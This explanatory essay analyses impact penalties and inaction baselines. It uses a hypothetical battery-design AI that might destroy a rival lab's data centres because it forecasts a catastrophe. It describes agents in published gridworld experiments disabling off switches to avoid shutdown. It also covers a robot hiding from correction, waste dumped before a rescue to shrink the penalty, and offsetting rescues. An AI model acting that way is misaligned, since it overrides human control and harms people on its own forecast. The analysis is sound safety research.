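# Inaction baselines when an AI predicts that others will cause a catastrophe

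## Impact penalties, inaction baselines and the forecast of other actors

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI system's reward that grows with how much the system changes the world. Researchers proposed it to keep a capable AI from doing something drastic during an ordinary task. The change is measured against a reference point, often the inaction baseline, which is a prediction of the state of the world if the AI had done nothing. This prediction has to include what everyone else would have done, which may include terrible things.

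Suppose a company assigns an AI to spend about two years designing a longer-lasting battery. The AI predicts that next spring a rival laboratory will release a dangerous system that will kill most people and end most industry, including the battery project. The AI could keep its project going by breaking into the rival's data centres and destroying them. An outside observer would see this as an enormous intervention. But in the inaction baseline most people are dead, and nearly everything anyone might value is more plentiful after the attack than without it. If the penalty counts only losses relative to the baseline, it is close to zero, and the attack scores as low-impact. A catastrophic baseline is an inaction baseline in which the AI predicts that other actors will cause a catastrophe. The papers that developed impact penalties don't work through such a case. The other actors in their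 examples are mostly people doing everyday things, such as eating dinner or crossing the road, so applying the formulas to a reckless rival extends that work.

### Why anyone wants the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that sound harmless, such as filtering the spam in an email account or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these goals roughly as intended, but a very powerful one could filter the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the tumour by killing the patient. A designer could add prohibitions to the goal, but would need more of them as the AI's powers grew. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose leaving the goal crude and requiring the AI to pursue it without changing the world in any important way.

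Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who did much of the later work, described the idea on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment". Specifying everything people want is hard, and a general rule about what they don't want may be easier to capture. She also granted that a useful penalty probably can't be completely value-neutral, since someone has to decide that a broken vase matters and a displaced air molecule doesn't.

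Current systems show a much milder form of the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. Excluding deliberately ambiguous requests, the figure was 4.1%. These changes were stray replies and wrongly cancelled meetings, and the benchmark identified them using a list of permitted changes, not a forecast. The result is evidence that a model can complete a task without leaving other things alone, but it is not evidence about whether an impact penalty would prevent the unauthorised changes.

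### The formula and its reference point

In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the AI receives at every time step

task reward − β × deviation(actual state, baseline state)

The deviation measure turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the penalty weight β sets how heavily that number counts against task reward. For example, an AI crossing a room can walk around a vase with only a small loss of time, so a moderate β is enough to make it avoid breaking the vase. But an AI making an omelette has to break eggs, so β should be low enough that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same structure but cap the task reward and leave the penalty uncapped, so that no gain on the task could outweigh unlimited impact.

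β is also hard to set. A designer can start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go from doing nothing to behaving dangerously in a single step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight (β) as three separate design decisions. The weight matters least in the battery case, because β multiplies the deviation that the other two choices produce, and if that deviation is zero, no value of β will deter the attack.

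The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. It works well when nothing but the AI changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues tested it where that isn't true, in a small simulated grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The AI is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a loss compared with the starting state, and the AI is penalized for it even though someone else caused it. With this baseline and either of the two main deviation measures, the trained AI knocked the dish off the belt, even with the best of eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300.

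The inaction baseline removes the problem. The diner would have eaten the sushi even if the AI had done nothing, so the AI incurs no penalty for letting it happen, and in the experiment it left the belt alone. This is the main reason inaction replaced the starting state as the baseline, and it is a good one, because an AI penalized for every change in its surroundings has an incentive to stop other people from living their lives. But the comparison cancels out whatever others would have done, whether that is a diner eating sushi or a laboratory causing a disaster. The experiment also gave the AI a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, so its support for the inaction baseline comes from a setting in which the forecast of the other actor could not be wrong.

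### What "doing nothing" means

Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction as the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To give this world some probability, they imagine the start signal passing through a wire and an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is then the probability distribution over worlds given that the signal failed. They note that people would react to the failure, most likely by trying to switch the AI on again, and that the AI would somehow have to ignore those later attempts.

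Later work mostly uses a version that is easier to compute, in which the AI exists but takes a "do nothing" action at every step. Lindner and colleagues note that the two versions can differ because an AI's presence alone can influence its environment. The difference could be large when there are rivals. If the other laboratory is cutting corners because it knows the battery company has a powerful AI, the race continues while that AI is idle, but it may not have happened if the AI had never run. In that case, only the idle version would give a baseline that includes the catastrophe. Krakovna adds in the AXRP interview that "doing nothing" is not well defined outside toy environments.

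One question is whether a baseline containing a disaster should serve as a reference point at all. A reader raised a similar question with Krakovna in the comments on her LessWrong post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). He suggested that the AI should depart from the default where it is bad and be penalized for departing from it where it is good. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents "what happens by default", not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the AI did not cause, whereas specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment. She added that if nobody deploys the AI and someone dies in the meantime, that death is not part of the AI's impact.

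This seems right as an answer about blame for other people's harm. The difficulty in the battery case is how to count the AI's own harm once other people's harm has lowered the baseline, and this answer leaves that open. Lindner and colleagues attribute the appeal of impact penalties to an assumption that the world is already arranged to suit humans, so that disturbing it is a fair proxy for damaging it. That assumption no longer holds in the world a catastrophic baseline describes.

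*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same assumption. Under its definition, an AI's performance can be catastrophic only if it falls below the value the world would attain with no AI deployed. The shortfall is measured on a scale whose lower mark is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences (in the game Minecraft, random blocks where a city might have stood). In the paper's examples, people have improved the world and continue to improve it, so the no-deployment value is high. Marklund and colleagues accept that it could be low in "contrived" cases. A confident forecast that a rival will cause ruin would also make it low, and an AI could then leave the world in a dreadful state without meeting the definition. They do take expectations over the designer's uncertainty, so an AI at least can't lower the threshold by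 using a more pessimistic model of its own.

### Stepwise inaction and rollouts

The inaction baseline has a defect unrelated to rivals. If an AI is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, the baseline is a broken vase, because the vase would have broken had the AI done nothing. After collecting its reward, the AI can therefore shrink the penalty by putting the vase back to be smashed. Undoing the effects of one's own action to return to the baseline is called offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the AI had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the new baseline is an intact vase. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative effects.

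Comparing states only one step after an action misses delayed effects. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, only the vase's position has changed a moment later. By the time the vase shatters, it would have done so even if the AI had done nothing at that step, so the comparison shows no difference. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts. The model predicts how the world would develop if the AI took the action and then did nothing, and how it would develop if the AI skipped the action and still did nothing afterward. The penalty is based on the difference between the two predictions.

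Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness here that resembles the problem of a catastrophic baseline. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The predicted crash already includes smaller harms, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. In their example the crash happens because the AI lets go of the wheel, and they suggest a better default, such as following the road. The penalty is calculated the same way when a rival laboratory would cause the catastrophe, but the AI doesn't control the laboratory, and it is less obvious what the better default would be.

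### Losses, changes and whose options count

The two best-known deviation measures compare options instead of physical objects. Relative reachability is the average amount by which possible states of the world have become harder for the AI to reach than they would be from the baseline. Attainable utility takes a set of arbitrary goals and averages how much the AI's ability to achieve each one has changed. Both fit a common form. For each state or goal, let d be its value in the baseline world minus its value in the actual world, so that a positive d is a loss. The measure then adds up either

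max(d, 0), which counts losses and ignores gains, or

|d|, which counts both alike.

If d is the baseline value minus the actual value, the loss-only measure is max(d, 0) and the every-change measure is |d|. If the baseline value is 10 and the actual value is 7, both give 3. If the actual value is 13, the loss-only measure gives 0 and the every-change measure still gives 3. Standard relative reachability is loss-only and attainable utility is every-change, though Krakovna and colleagues stress that either could use the other rule. In the battery case, the AI's attack gets almost no penalty under the loss-only measure but a huge one under the every-change measure, because billions of people are alive who are dead in the baseline.

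That contrast presupposes a measure that is sensitive to what happens to people. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call reachability and attainable utility "indexical", meaning that they track what the AI itself can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes such measures for taking the agent's perspective and leaving human capability unmeasured. Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility, conceded in the discussion under Krakovna's post that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the calculation. A distant data centre might not show up either. A catastrophe might not lower the baseline on such a measure if the AI's own servers would survive it intact. Other work builds on people's options instead. For example, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) has the AI directly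 pursue a measure of human power. With a measure of that sort, a forecast of mass death lowers the baseline as far as it can go.

### Where other actors enter the calculation

The AI predicts other people's behavior at three points, using its own probability estimates each time. The most visible is the baseline, which depends on what the rival would have done if the AI had stayed idle.

The rollouts also include such predictions, and the timing of the predicted events matters. Krakovna and colleagues multiply by a discount factor for each step, so later states count for less. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and the rival's disaster happens after 100 steps, with value constant until then and zero afterwards. The disaster then removes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the rollout's total value. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) A method that compares the two rollouts at a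 single step before the disaster would miss it.

The penalty also depends on how the AI predicts others will respond to its action. The destroyed laboratory might rebuild, or a competitor might finish the same dangerous system a few months later. The catastrophe then occurs whether or not the AI acts, so predicting it does not reduce the penalty for destroying the laboratory. Lindner and colleagues observe that a rollout after the AI's action normally assumes the AI does nothing further, so an AI can plan a jump but not its landing. Under this assumption, mild interference that the AI would have to keep up appears futile, because the rival recovers in the rollout as soon as the AI stops. With a loss-only measure, permanently disabling the rival in a single action can therefore carry a smaller penalty than mild interference.

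All of these predictions will be uncertain. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. She wanted the AI to leave the sushi alone if the person was coming and not to destroy it if the person wasn't, which requires a comparison with one specific course of events rather than an average over several. She proposed fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a simulation, but did not find this satisfying because it is unclear what would correspond to the seed in the real world. With a rival laboratory, then, the AI has only p, its estimated probability that other actors cause the catastrophe if it does nothing, and the penalty it calculates for the attack depends on p.

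## How a predicted catastrophe makes drastic action free when only losses count

How high p must be before the attack carries only a small penalty depends on the numbers in the battery case. The numbers here are illustrative and come from no published paper. Suppose the deviation measure tracks what people can still achieve, on a scale where the ordinary world is worth 100 and the world after the catastrophe is worth 0. The AI can disable all rival projects by force, wrecking data centres in several countries and causing deaths, retaliation and the loss of computing that hospitals and banks rely on. The attack leaves the world at 40 for certain. It also ends the danger, so no rival rebuilds. The attack gains the AI 10 on its battery task, and β is 1. Doing nothing gains 0 and incurs no penalty, so the AI prefers the attack whenever its penalty is below 10.

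With a loss-only measure, if p is 0, the attack lowers the number of people from 100 to 40, the penalty is 60, and the AI does not attack. If p is 1, the attack raises the number from 0 to 40, the penalty is 0, and the AI attacks. For values of p between 0 and 1, the result depends on whether the AI averages over possible futures before or after it counts losses.

### Averaging before or after counting losses

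Suppose the AI takes expectations first. The baseline is worth 100 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, which averages to 100(1 − p). The attack leaves 40, so the penalty is

max(100(1 − p) − 40, 0) = max(60 − 100p, 0)

Now suppose the AI counts losses outcome by outcome and averages at the end. With probability 1 − p the rivals would have caused no catastrophe, and the attack loses 60. With probability p the baseline is 0, and the attack's 40 is a gain, which a loss-only measure ignores. The penalty is

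(1 − p) × 60 + p × 0 = 60(1 − p)

| p | Average baseline value | Penalty, expectations first | Penalty, outcome by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 55 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The two penalties differ most at p = 0.6. The average baseline there is 40, the same as what the attack leaves, so averaging before measuring losses gives no penalty. But there is still a 40% chance that no catastrophe was coming and the AI wrecked a healthy world needlessly. A loss-only measure is supposed to ignore gains, but averaging first lets gains in the catastrophic futures cancel losses in the ordinary ones. Measuring the loss in each outcome before averaging prevents this, and the resulting penalty is always at least as large.

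Published proposals include both versions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, build the attainable-utility penalty from Q-values, which are expected totals of future reward, so they average before comparing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also subtracts the estimated value of doing nothing from the estimated value of acting, and it penalises only negative effects. Naiff and Goel compare before averaging in one general penalty, which is the expected size of the difference between the actual world and a baseline that is itself random. They don't present the order of averaging as a safety decision, but in the running example it determines whether the penalty for the attack is 0 or 24 at p = 0.6.

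When the AI counts losses outcome by outcome, it has to decide which actual future to compare with which baseline future. Suppose it is considering a memo about cathodes that would affect nothing, and p is 0.3. If the AI draws the future with the memo and the future without it separately, then 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) the baseline draw is ordinary and the memo draw ends in catastrophe. Each such pair counts as a loss of 100, so the memo gets a penalty of 21 and the AI won't write it. To avoid this, the AI must hold the rivals' behavior fixed across the comparison, which is what Krakovna's fixed random seed was meant to do. An advantage of taking expectations first is that the memo's penalty is 70 − 70 = 0 without this step.

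Lindner and colleagues describe an alternative that compares whole probability distributions, based on a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein. The AI would calculate the probability of each state under its own actions and under the baseline, averaging out every disturbance it didn't cause. The penalty would be the distance between the two distributions. The memo would incur no penalty, since the distributions are identical. The attack would be penalized even at p = 0.6, because a certain 40 differs from a 40% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 0. Such a distance normally counts improvements too, so it behaves more like an every-change measure. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation.

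### When the attack pays

The attack pays when β times the penalty is less than 10. Solving for p gives

p > 0.6 − 0.1/β, with expectations first

p > 1 − 1/(6β), outcome by outcome

At β = 1 the thresholds are 0.5 and about 0.83. Changing the weight moves both of them:

| β | Threshold, expectations first | Threshold, outcome by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
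| 10 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

At a β of one sixth both thresholds are zero, and with any lower weight the AI attacks even a world in no danger. Raising β can bring the threshold as close to 1 as the designer likes when the penalty is calculated outcome by outcome, but when expectations are taken first the threshold never rises above 0.6, because beyond that point there is no penalty for β to multiply. A large β also interferes with ordinary work. At β = 100, the AI won't place an order for lithium that gains it 10 and leaves other people 0.2 worse off, because the penalty is 20.

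These thresholds also make it hard to choose β by testing. If the AI forecasts p = 0.05 during testing, the penalty for the attack is more than five times the gain, and β = 1 seems large enough. But if the AI later learns something that raises p to 0.6, the attack carries no penalty when expectations are taken first, even though the design hasn't changed.

The ceiling of 0.6 comes from how much value the attack leaves. In general, taking expectations first removes the penalty once p reaches the fraction of value that the attack destroys. The penalty therefore disappears at a lower probability of catastrophe when the attack is less destructive, which is reasonable up to a point. But an attack that permanently destroys a tenth of everything people can achieve would score as having no impact if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten.

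The fixed gain of 10 is a simplification. In the battery case, the AI gains mainly by saving its project, which needs saving only if the catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the attack gains 10 only in those futures, the expected gain is 10p, and the thresholds at β = 1 rise slightly, to about 0.55 and 0.86.

An AI would usually have options besides attacking and doing nothing. Suppose it could also stop the rivals by sending regulators proof of the danger, which leaves 95 for certain and gains 9 on the task. At p = 0.6, neither action has a penalty if expectations are taken first, so the AI chooses the attack for one extra point of task reward. If the penalty is instead calculated outcome by outcome, the attack scores 10 − 24 = −14 and the warning scores 9 − 2 = 7. The AI then prefers the warning until p is about 0.98, compared with 0.59 when expectations come first. I think this is the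 worst consequence of taking expectations first. Even someone who thinks the AI should stop the rivals would want it to use the least destructive means, but once p reaches 0.6, the penalty is zero for both actions.

Naiff and Goel discuss a smaller case, in which an AI restrains a person who it believes might commit a crime. They judge that the action has debatable value but high impact, so the AI should avoid it. A measure that counts only losses may not penalize the action. Suppose the crime would cause a loss of 30 and the restraint causes a loss of 5. If the measure calculates expected losses before comparing action with inaction, the penalty disappears once the AI puts the chance of the crime at one in six.

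Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe behaves similarly, because it also compares expected values. If the lower mark on their scale is 0 in the running example, the attack's expected value is 58% of the way down from the no-deployment value to that mark when the designer puts p at 0.05, and 43% of the way down at 0.3. At 0.6 it is no lower than the no-deployment value, although the attack does the same damage in all three cases.

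### How soon the catastrophe comes

So far the catastrophe has arrived at once. In the discounted rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues use, with discount factor γ and weights that add up to 1, a catastrophe at step T leaves the baseline with 100(1 − γ^T) instead of 0. If the attack's damage is immediate, the penalty with expectations first becomes

max(60 − 100pγ^T, 0)

Delaying the catastrophe thus has the same effect as making it less likely. With γ = 0.99 and T = 50, the attack is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.83, and when T is 69 or more, it isn't worthwhile even if the catastrophe is certain.

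If each step is a day, an AI that is certain of a disaster next spring would leave the rivals alone all autumn, and the attack would become worthwhile a little over two months before the disaster. Its good behavior in the autumn would be no evidence about what it would do later. A designer might raise γ to 0.999 so that the penalty covers slow-acting harms, but the attack would then become worthwhile almost two years ahead.

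### Harm that the catastrophe would have swallowed

The attack incurs no penalty because it prevents the catastrophe. A baseline that includes a catastrophe also lowers the penalty for harm that does nothing to prevent it, because the catastrophe would soon have destroyed whatever the AI damages.

Suppose the disaster comes at step T whatever the AI does, and the AI does a permanent harm h now. The two rollouts differ by h at every step before T and by nothing afterwards, when both are worth 0. With the weights (1 − γ)γ^k, the penalty before multiplying by β is

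(1 − γ) × (h + γh + … + γ^(T−1)h) = h(1 − γ^T)

Without a disaster, the penalty would be h. With γ = 0.99, it is about 10% of h if the disaster is 10 steps away and 63% if it is 100 steps away. With γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, the penalty is about 4% and 33% of h. Suppose the AI can gain 10 by dumping battery waste in a reservoir, which does permanent harm of 20 to people. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the gain exceeds the penalty if the disaster is at most 68 steps away.

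If the disaster has probability p, the penalty is h(1 − pγ^T). Both methods of averaging give this result because the harm is a loss in every future, and an every-change measure gives it too. The penalty falls steadily as p rises, with no threshold. At T = 10 it is about 73% of h when p is 0.3, 46% when p is 0.6 and 14% when p is 0.95. Even an AI that can't affect the rivals would take less care over the side effects of its ordinary work as its forecast got worse.

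The nearest published case is Krakovna and colleagues' example of the coffee spilt on the winding road, where T in the formula is very small. If the car would leave the road three steps after the AI let go of the wheel, the AI would receive about 3% of the usual penalty for the stain. Lindner and colleagues add that measuring from the start doesn't always help, since an AI may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that needs a continuous series of actions and becomes harmful when interrupted.

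The car example differs from the rival laboratory because the AI doesn't intend to let go of the wheel, so the crash never happens and the coffee stain remains. If the rivals are going to cause a catastrophe and nobody stops them, the AI's harm lasts only until step T, and a low penalty is accurate. The penalty is too low if the forecast is wrong, or if somebody prevents the catastrophe after the AI has done the harm.

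The AI itself could be the one that prevents the disaster. Suppose it uses the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts, and the disaster is 10 steps away. It dumps the waste, receives a penalty of about 1.9, and then stops the rivals by some harmless means, which a loss-only measure doesn't penalise. People are permanently worse off by 20, but the AI has been penalised for less than a tenth of that. If it had stopped the rivals first, the new baseline would not have included the disaster, and dumping the waste would have received the full penalty of 20. An AI planning to do both therefore has a reason to dump the waste first.

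### The off-switch experiments

The closest experimental evidence concerns a different predicted loss, the AI's own shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues used a small gridworld in which the AI can disable an off switch on its way to a goal. If it leaves the switch alone, the episode ends before it reaches the goal. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the AI to disable the switch when they counted only losses, and to leave it alone when they counted every change. The researchers used the best of the eight values of β for each design, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the loss-only result.

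Turner and colleagues, who designed the gridworld, explain that an AI that has been switched off can achieve almost none of its possible goals. If it predicts that doing nothing leads to shutdown, the baseline is close to zero, and staying on counts as a gain. In their example, a factory robot hides in the building to avoid correction, and a loss-only measure would not penalise it for hiding. The calculation is the same as for the attack at p = 1.

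In their own version of the test, the episode ends unless the AI disables the switch within two time steps, so the AI can reach the goal only by disabling it. The AI earns 1 for reaching the goal, but a hidden score subtracts 2 for disabling the switch, so the best result is to leave the switch alone and fail at the task. Most of the AIs planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and the attainable-utility penalty used 30 randomly generated goals. The every-change version accepted shutdown with either inaction baseline. The loss-only version disabled the switch even with the stepwise baseline, and so did relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline.

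A version that counted every change but looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. An AI that does nothing now can still disable the switch on its next move, so its one-step baseline doesn't include the shutdown. Turner and colleagues calculate that, for the single goal of staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when the comparison covers one step, but 1/(1 − γ) when it includes the shutdown, which is 250 at γ = 0.996. A one-step baseline would likewise omit a catastrophe that the AI could still prevent on its next move.

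The two papers disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents did not disable the switch under any penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The agent that Turner and colleagues tested with a starting-state baseline did disable the switch, which they attribute to the same problem with delayed effects. The papers agree about loss-only measures combined with an inaction baseline, the combination that matters for the battery case.

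Even so, the experiments differ greatly from the case of a rival laboratory. The shutdown was certain, so they didn't test how behavior changes with p. Disabling the switch hurt nobody else in the grid, so they had no equivalent of the fall from 100 to 40. The measures also tracked the AI's own options. The experiments support the claim that a loss-only measure doesn't discourage an AI from escaping a predicted loss, but the thresholds for accepting large harm to others come only from arithmetic.

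Krakovna and colleagues also report that the pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted AI gets stuck and the episode continues. The result therefore depends partly on how the simulation represents the loss. Likewise, the penalty for the attack depends partly on how the AI's model represents the catastrophe. If the model gave the survivors 50 instead of 0, the average baseline would never fall below 50. The penalty would then never fall below 10, and at β = 1 the attack would not be worthwhile at any p.

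## How rescue becomes costly when every change counts

An obvious repair is to count gains as well as losses. This worked in the off-switch gridworlds, where AIs penalized for every change accepted shutdown. In the battery case, it usually raises the penalty for the attack. But it also penalizes saving people, and the penalty for a rescue grows with the certainty of the catastrophe.

If the AI takes expectations first, the penalty for the attack becomes

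|100(1 − p) − 40| = |60 − 100p|

and if it compares outcome by outcome, the penalty is

(1 − p) × 60 + p × 40 = 60 − 20p

The AI could also rescue everyone gently, say by showing the rivals a flaw in their system that they then repair. This leaves the world at 100, which is no change if no catastrophe was coming and a rise from 0 if one was, so the penalty is 100p. Or the AI could cause the catastrophe itself by building and running the same dangerous system. This changes nothing if the rivals would have caused it anyway and lowers the world from 100 to 0 if they wouldn't have, so the penalty is 100(1 − p). The order of averaging makes no difference for these two actions.

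| p | Causing the catastrophe | Attack, expectations first | Attack, outcome by outcome | Gentle rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 55 | 59 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 54 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0 | 48 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 35 | 41 | 95 |

At p = 0.95, ending the world costs 5 and saving it costs 95. The penalty measures distance from the forecast, and the forecast is almost entirely catastrophe, so an action that brings about what the AI already expected hardly counts as a change. When the AI compares outcome by outcome, the effect has a simple form. If an action leaves the world at x for certain, its penalty is

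(1 − p)(100 − x) + px = 100(1 − p) + (2p − 1)x

Each unit of value that the action leaves behind adds 2p − 1 to the penalty. When p is below one half, that number is negative, so better results lower the penalty. At exactly one half, all three actions have a penalty of 50. Above one half, better results raise the penalty, and the attack has a smaller penalty than the gentle rescue only because it saves less. The attack also has a smaller penalty than the warning to regulators, which left the world at 95. For example, at p = 0.6 the penalty is 48 for the attack and 59 for the warning.

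If the AI takes expectations before computing the penalty, the penalty is smallest when the resulting world is worth exactly 100(1 − p). At p = 0.6, the attack leaves such a world, so it has no penalty even though every change counts. At β = 1 the AI attacks when p is between 0.5 and 0.7, and at β = 10 when p is between 0.59 and 0.61. A larger weight narrows this range but never eliminates it. If the AI instead computes the penalty for each outcome before taking expectations, the penalty is always at least 40, so at β = 1 the AI never attacks.

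The penalty at p = 0.6 is zero partly because the example uses a single scale. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a penalty equal to the largest difference the AI makes to the expected value of any function in a large set of utility functions. Suppose one function measures the computing that hospitals and banks rely on, and its value is 100 in the ordinary world, 0 after the catastrophe and 10 after the attack. At p = 0.6 its average baseline is 40, so the penalty for the attack is 30 instead of 0. The penalty would be zero only if the attack matched the average baseline on every function.

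A loss-only measure gives the same penalty for causing the catastrophe, 100(1 − p). At β = 1, an AI that could earn 10 by running the dangerous system itself would do so under either rule once p passed 0.9. The rules differ on rescue, which only the every-change rule penalizes.

Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't solve this problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A better weight can change whether the AI acts at all, but it multiplies every penalty equally. At p = 0.95, ending the world would therefore still get the smallest penalty, and saving it gently would get the largest.

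The penalty for rescue also depends on timing. With discounted rollouts, a gentle rescue incurs a penalty of 100pγ^T when the catastrophe is T steps away. Suppose γ is 0.99, β is 1, the catastrophe is certain and the AI gains 10 by preventing it. The AI then prevents it only if at least 230 steps remain. By contrast, an AI with a loss-only measure left the rivals alone until the disaster was close.

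Researchers have noticed milder versions of this problem. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing all differences can get in the way of desirable change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. A penalty on all impact would discourage it from doing so. They also describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the mass of its waste. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless, and no weighting of the penalty gives a satisfactory result. Similarly, the penalty favors the attack over the gentle rescue because the attack is a smaller change, even though it is worse. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure needs some notion of value, but specifying that notion brings back the difficulty impact penalties were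 meant to avoid.

### Choosing the categories of world

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed measures divides possible worlds into coarse categories, without placing them on a scale of value, and compares the probability of each category with the AI on and with it off. The penalty is the largest difference for any category. They would define the categories by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. Nobody has to measure the facts precisely, because the AI only estimates the probabilities.

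The simplest useful division of outcomes in the running example has three categories: an ordinary world, a catastrophe, and a world that the AI controls. With the AI off, their probabilities are 1 − p, p and 0. If the AI takes over for certain, the third probability rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 1 whatever p is. A gentle rescue raises the probability of an ordinary world from 1 − p to 1, so its penalty is p. The penalty for causing the catastrophe is 1 − p.

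Suppose the designer uses only two categories, ordinary and catastrophe. The AI-controlled world then has to go into one of them.

| Action | Three categories | AI control filed under "ordinary" | AI control filed under "catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1 | p | 1 − p |
| Gentle rescue | p | p | p |
| Causing the disaster | 1 − p | 1 − p | 1 − p |

Let p be the forecast probability of catastrophe if the AI does nothing. If people survive a takeover and the designer classifies the outcome as "ordinary", the penalty is p, the same as for a gentle rescue. At p = 0.05 that is almost no penalty, so it fails when the world is in least danger. Classifying the outcome as "catastrophe", though it sounds more cautious, gives a penalty of only 0.05 when p is 0.95. To keep the penalty large at every p, the designer has to put the takeover in a category that is very unlikely under the forecast.

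This is hard in the battery case because the catastrophe might be a takeover by the rivals' system. The category "controlled by an AI" would then already have probability p in the baseline, so the penalty for a takeover by the battery AI would be 1 − p. The category would have to specify which AI is in control. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude facts that depend too directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. "Controlled by this AI" is close to being such a fact, though merely running the AI would not make it true.

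Very fine categories cause a different problem. Suppose each of the three categories splits into 1,000 equally likely versions. An AI that takes over and steers the world into one version still gets a penalty of 1. If it takes over but leaves the version to chance, the penalty is only 0.001, because no single version's probability rises by more than that. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. Adding up the differences across all the categories and halving the total would give both takeovers a penalty of 1.

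Fine categories also lower the penalty for rescue. If a gentle rescue leaves it to chance which version of the ordinary world results, the largest single difference is p/1,000. Causing the disaster in the same way gives a difference of (1 − p)/1,000, so at p = 0.95 the penalty for rescue is still 19 times as large. With the halved total, the two penalties return to p and 1 − p. Under that rule, any division that separates the ordinary world from the catastrophe gives a gentle rescue a penalty of at least p, because the rescue changes which of the two will happen. The designer can penalize a takeover heavily this way, but can't avoid also penalizing the AI for saving everyone.

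Naiff and Goel argue that a designer can't choose the categories without referring to human values. They describe an AI that notices its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. They expect people to agree about impact more easily than about value, and suggest treating an action as high-impact if any person would consider it so. But nearly everyone would say that saving most of humanity has an enormous impact, so agreement about impact would not reduce the penalty for rescue.

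### Putting the vase back

Offsetting makes this worse, because an AI can rescue something, collect its reward and then undo the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the vase on the conveyor belt in a gridworld. The AI gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps, so it has time to put the vase back.

With the inaction baseline, all penalties that used the every-change rule led the AI to do this. Each result is an average over 20 runs, using the best of the eight weights tested for that design. An AI with no impact penalty achieved 98% of the best possible score, so the penalty caused the damage here.

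The results for loss-only measures varied. With undiscounted relative reachability, the AI left the vase safe. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it counted as no loss and there was nothing to offset. With discounting, which gives less weight to states further away, moving the vase incurred a penalty and the AI put it back. Attainable utility with the loss-only rule avoided offsetting in some runs, which the researchers attribute to training problems. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the experiments, describes the deviation measure as a filter on the baseline's properties, which can let through or block the incentive to offset that the inaction baseline creates.

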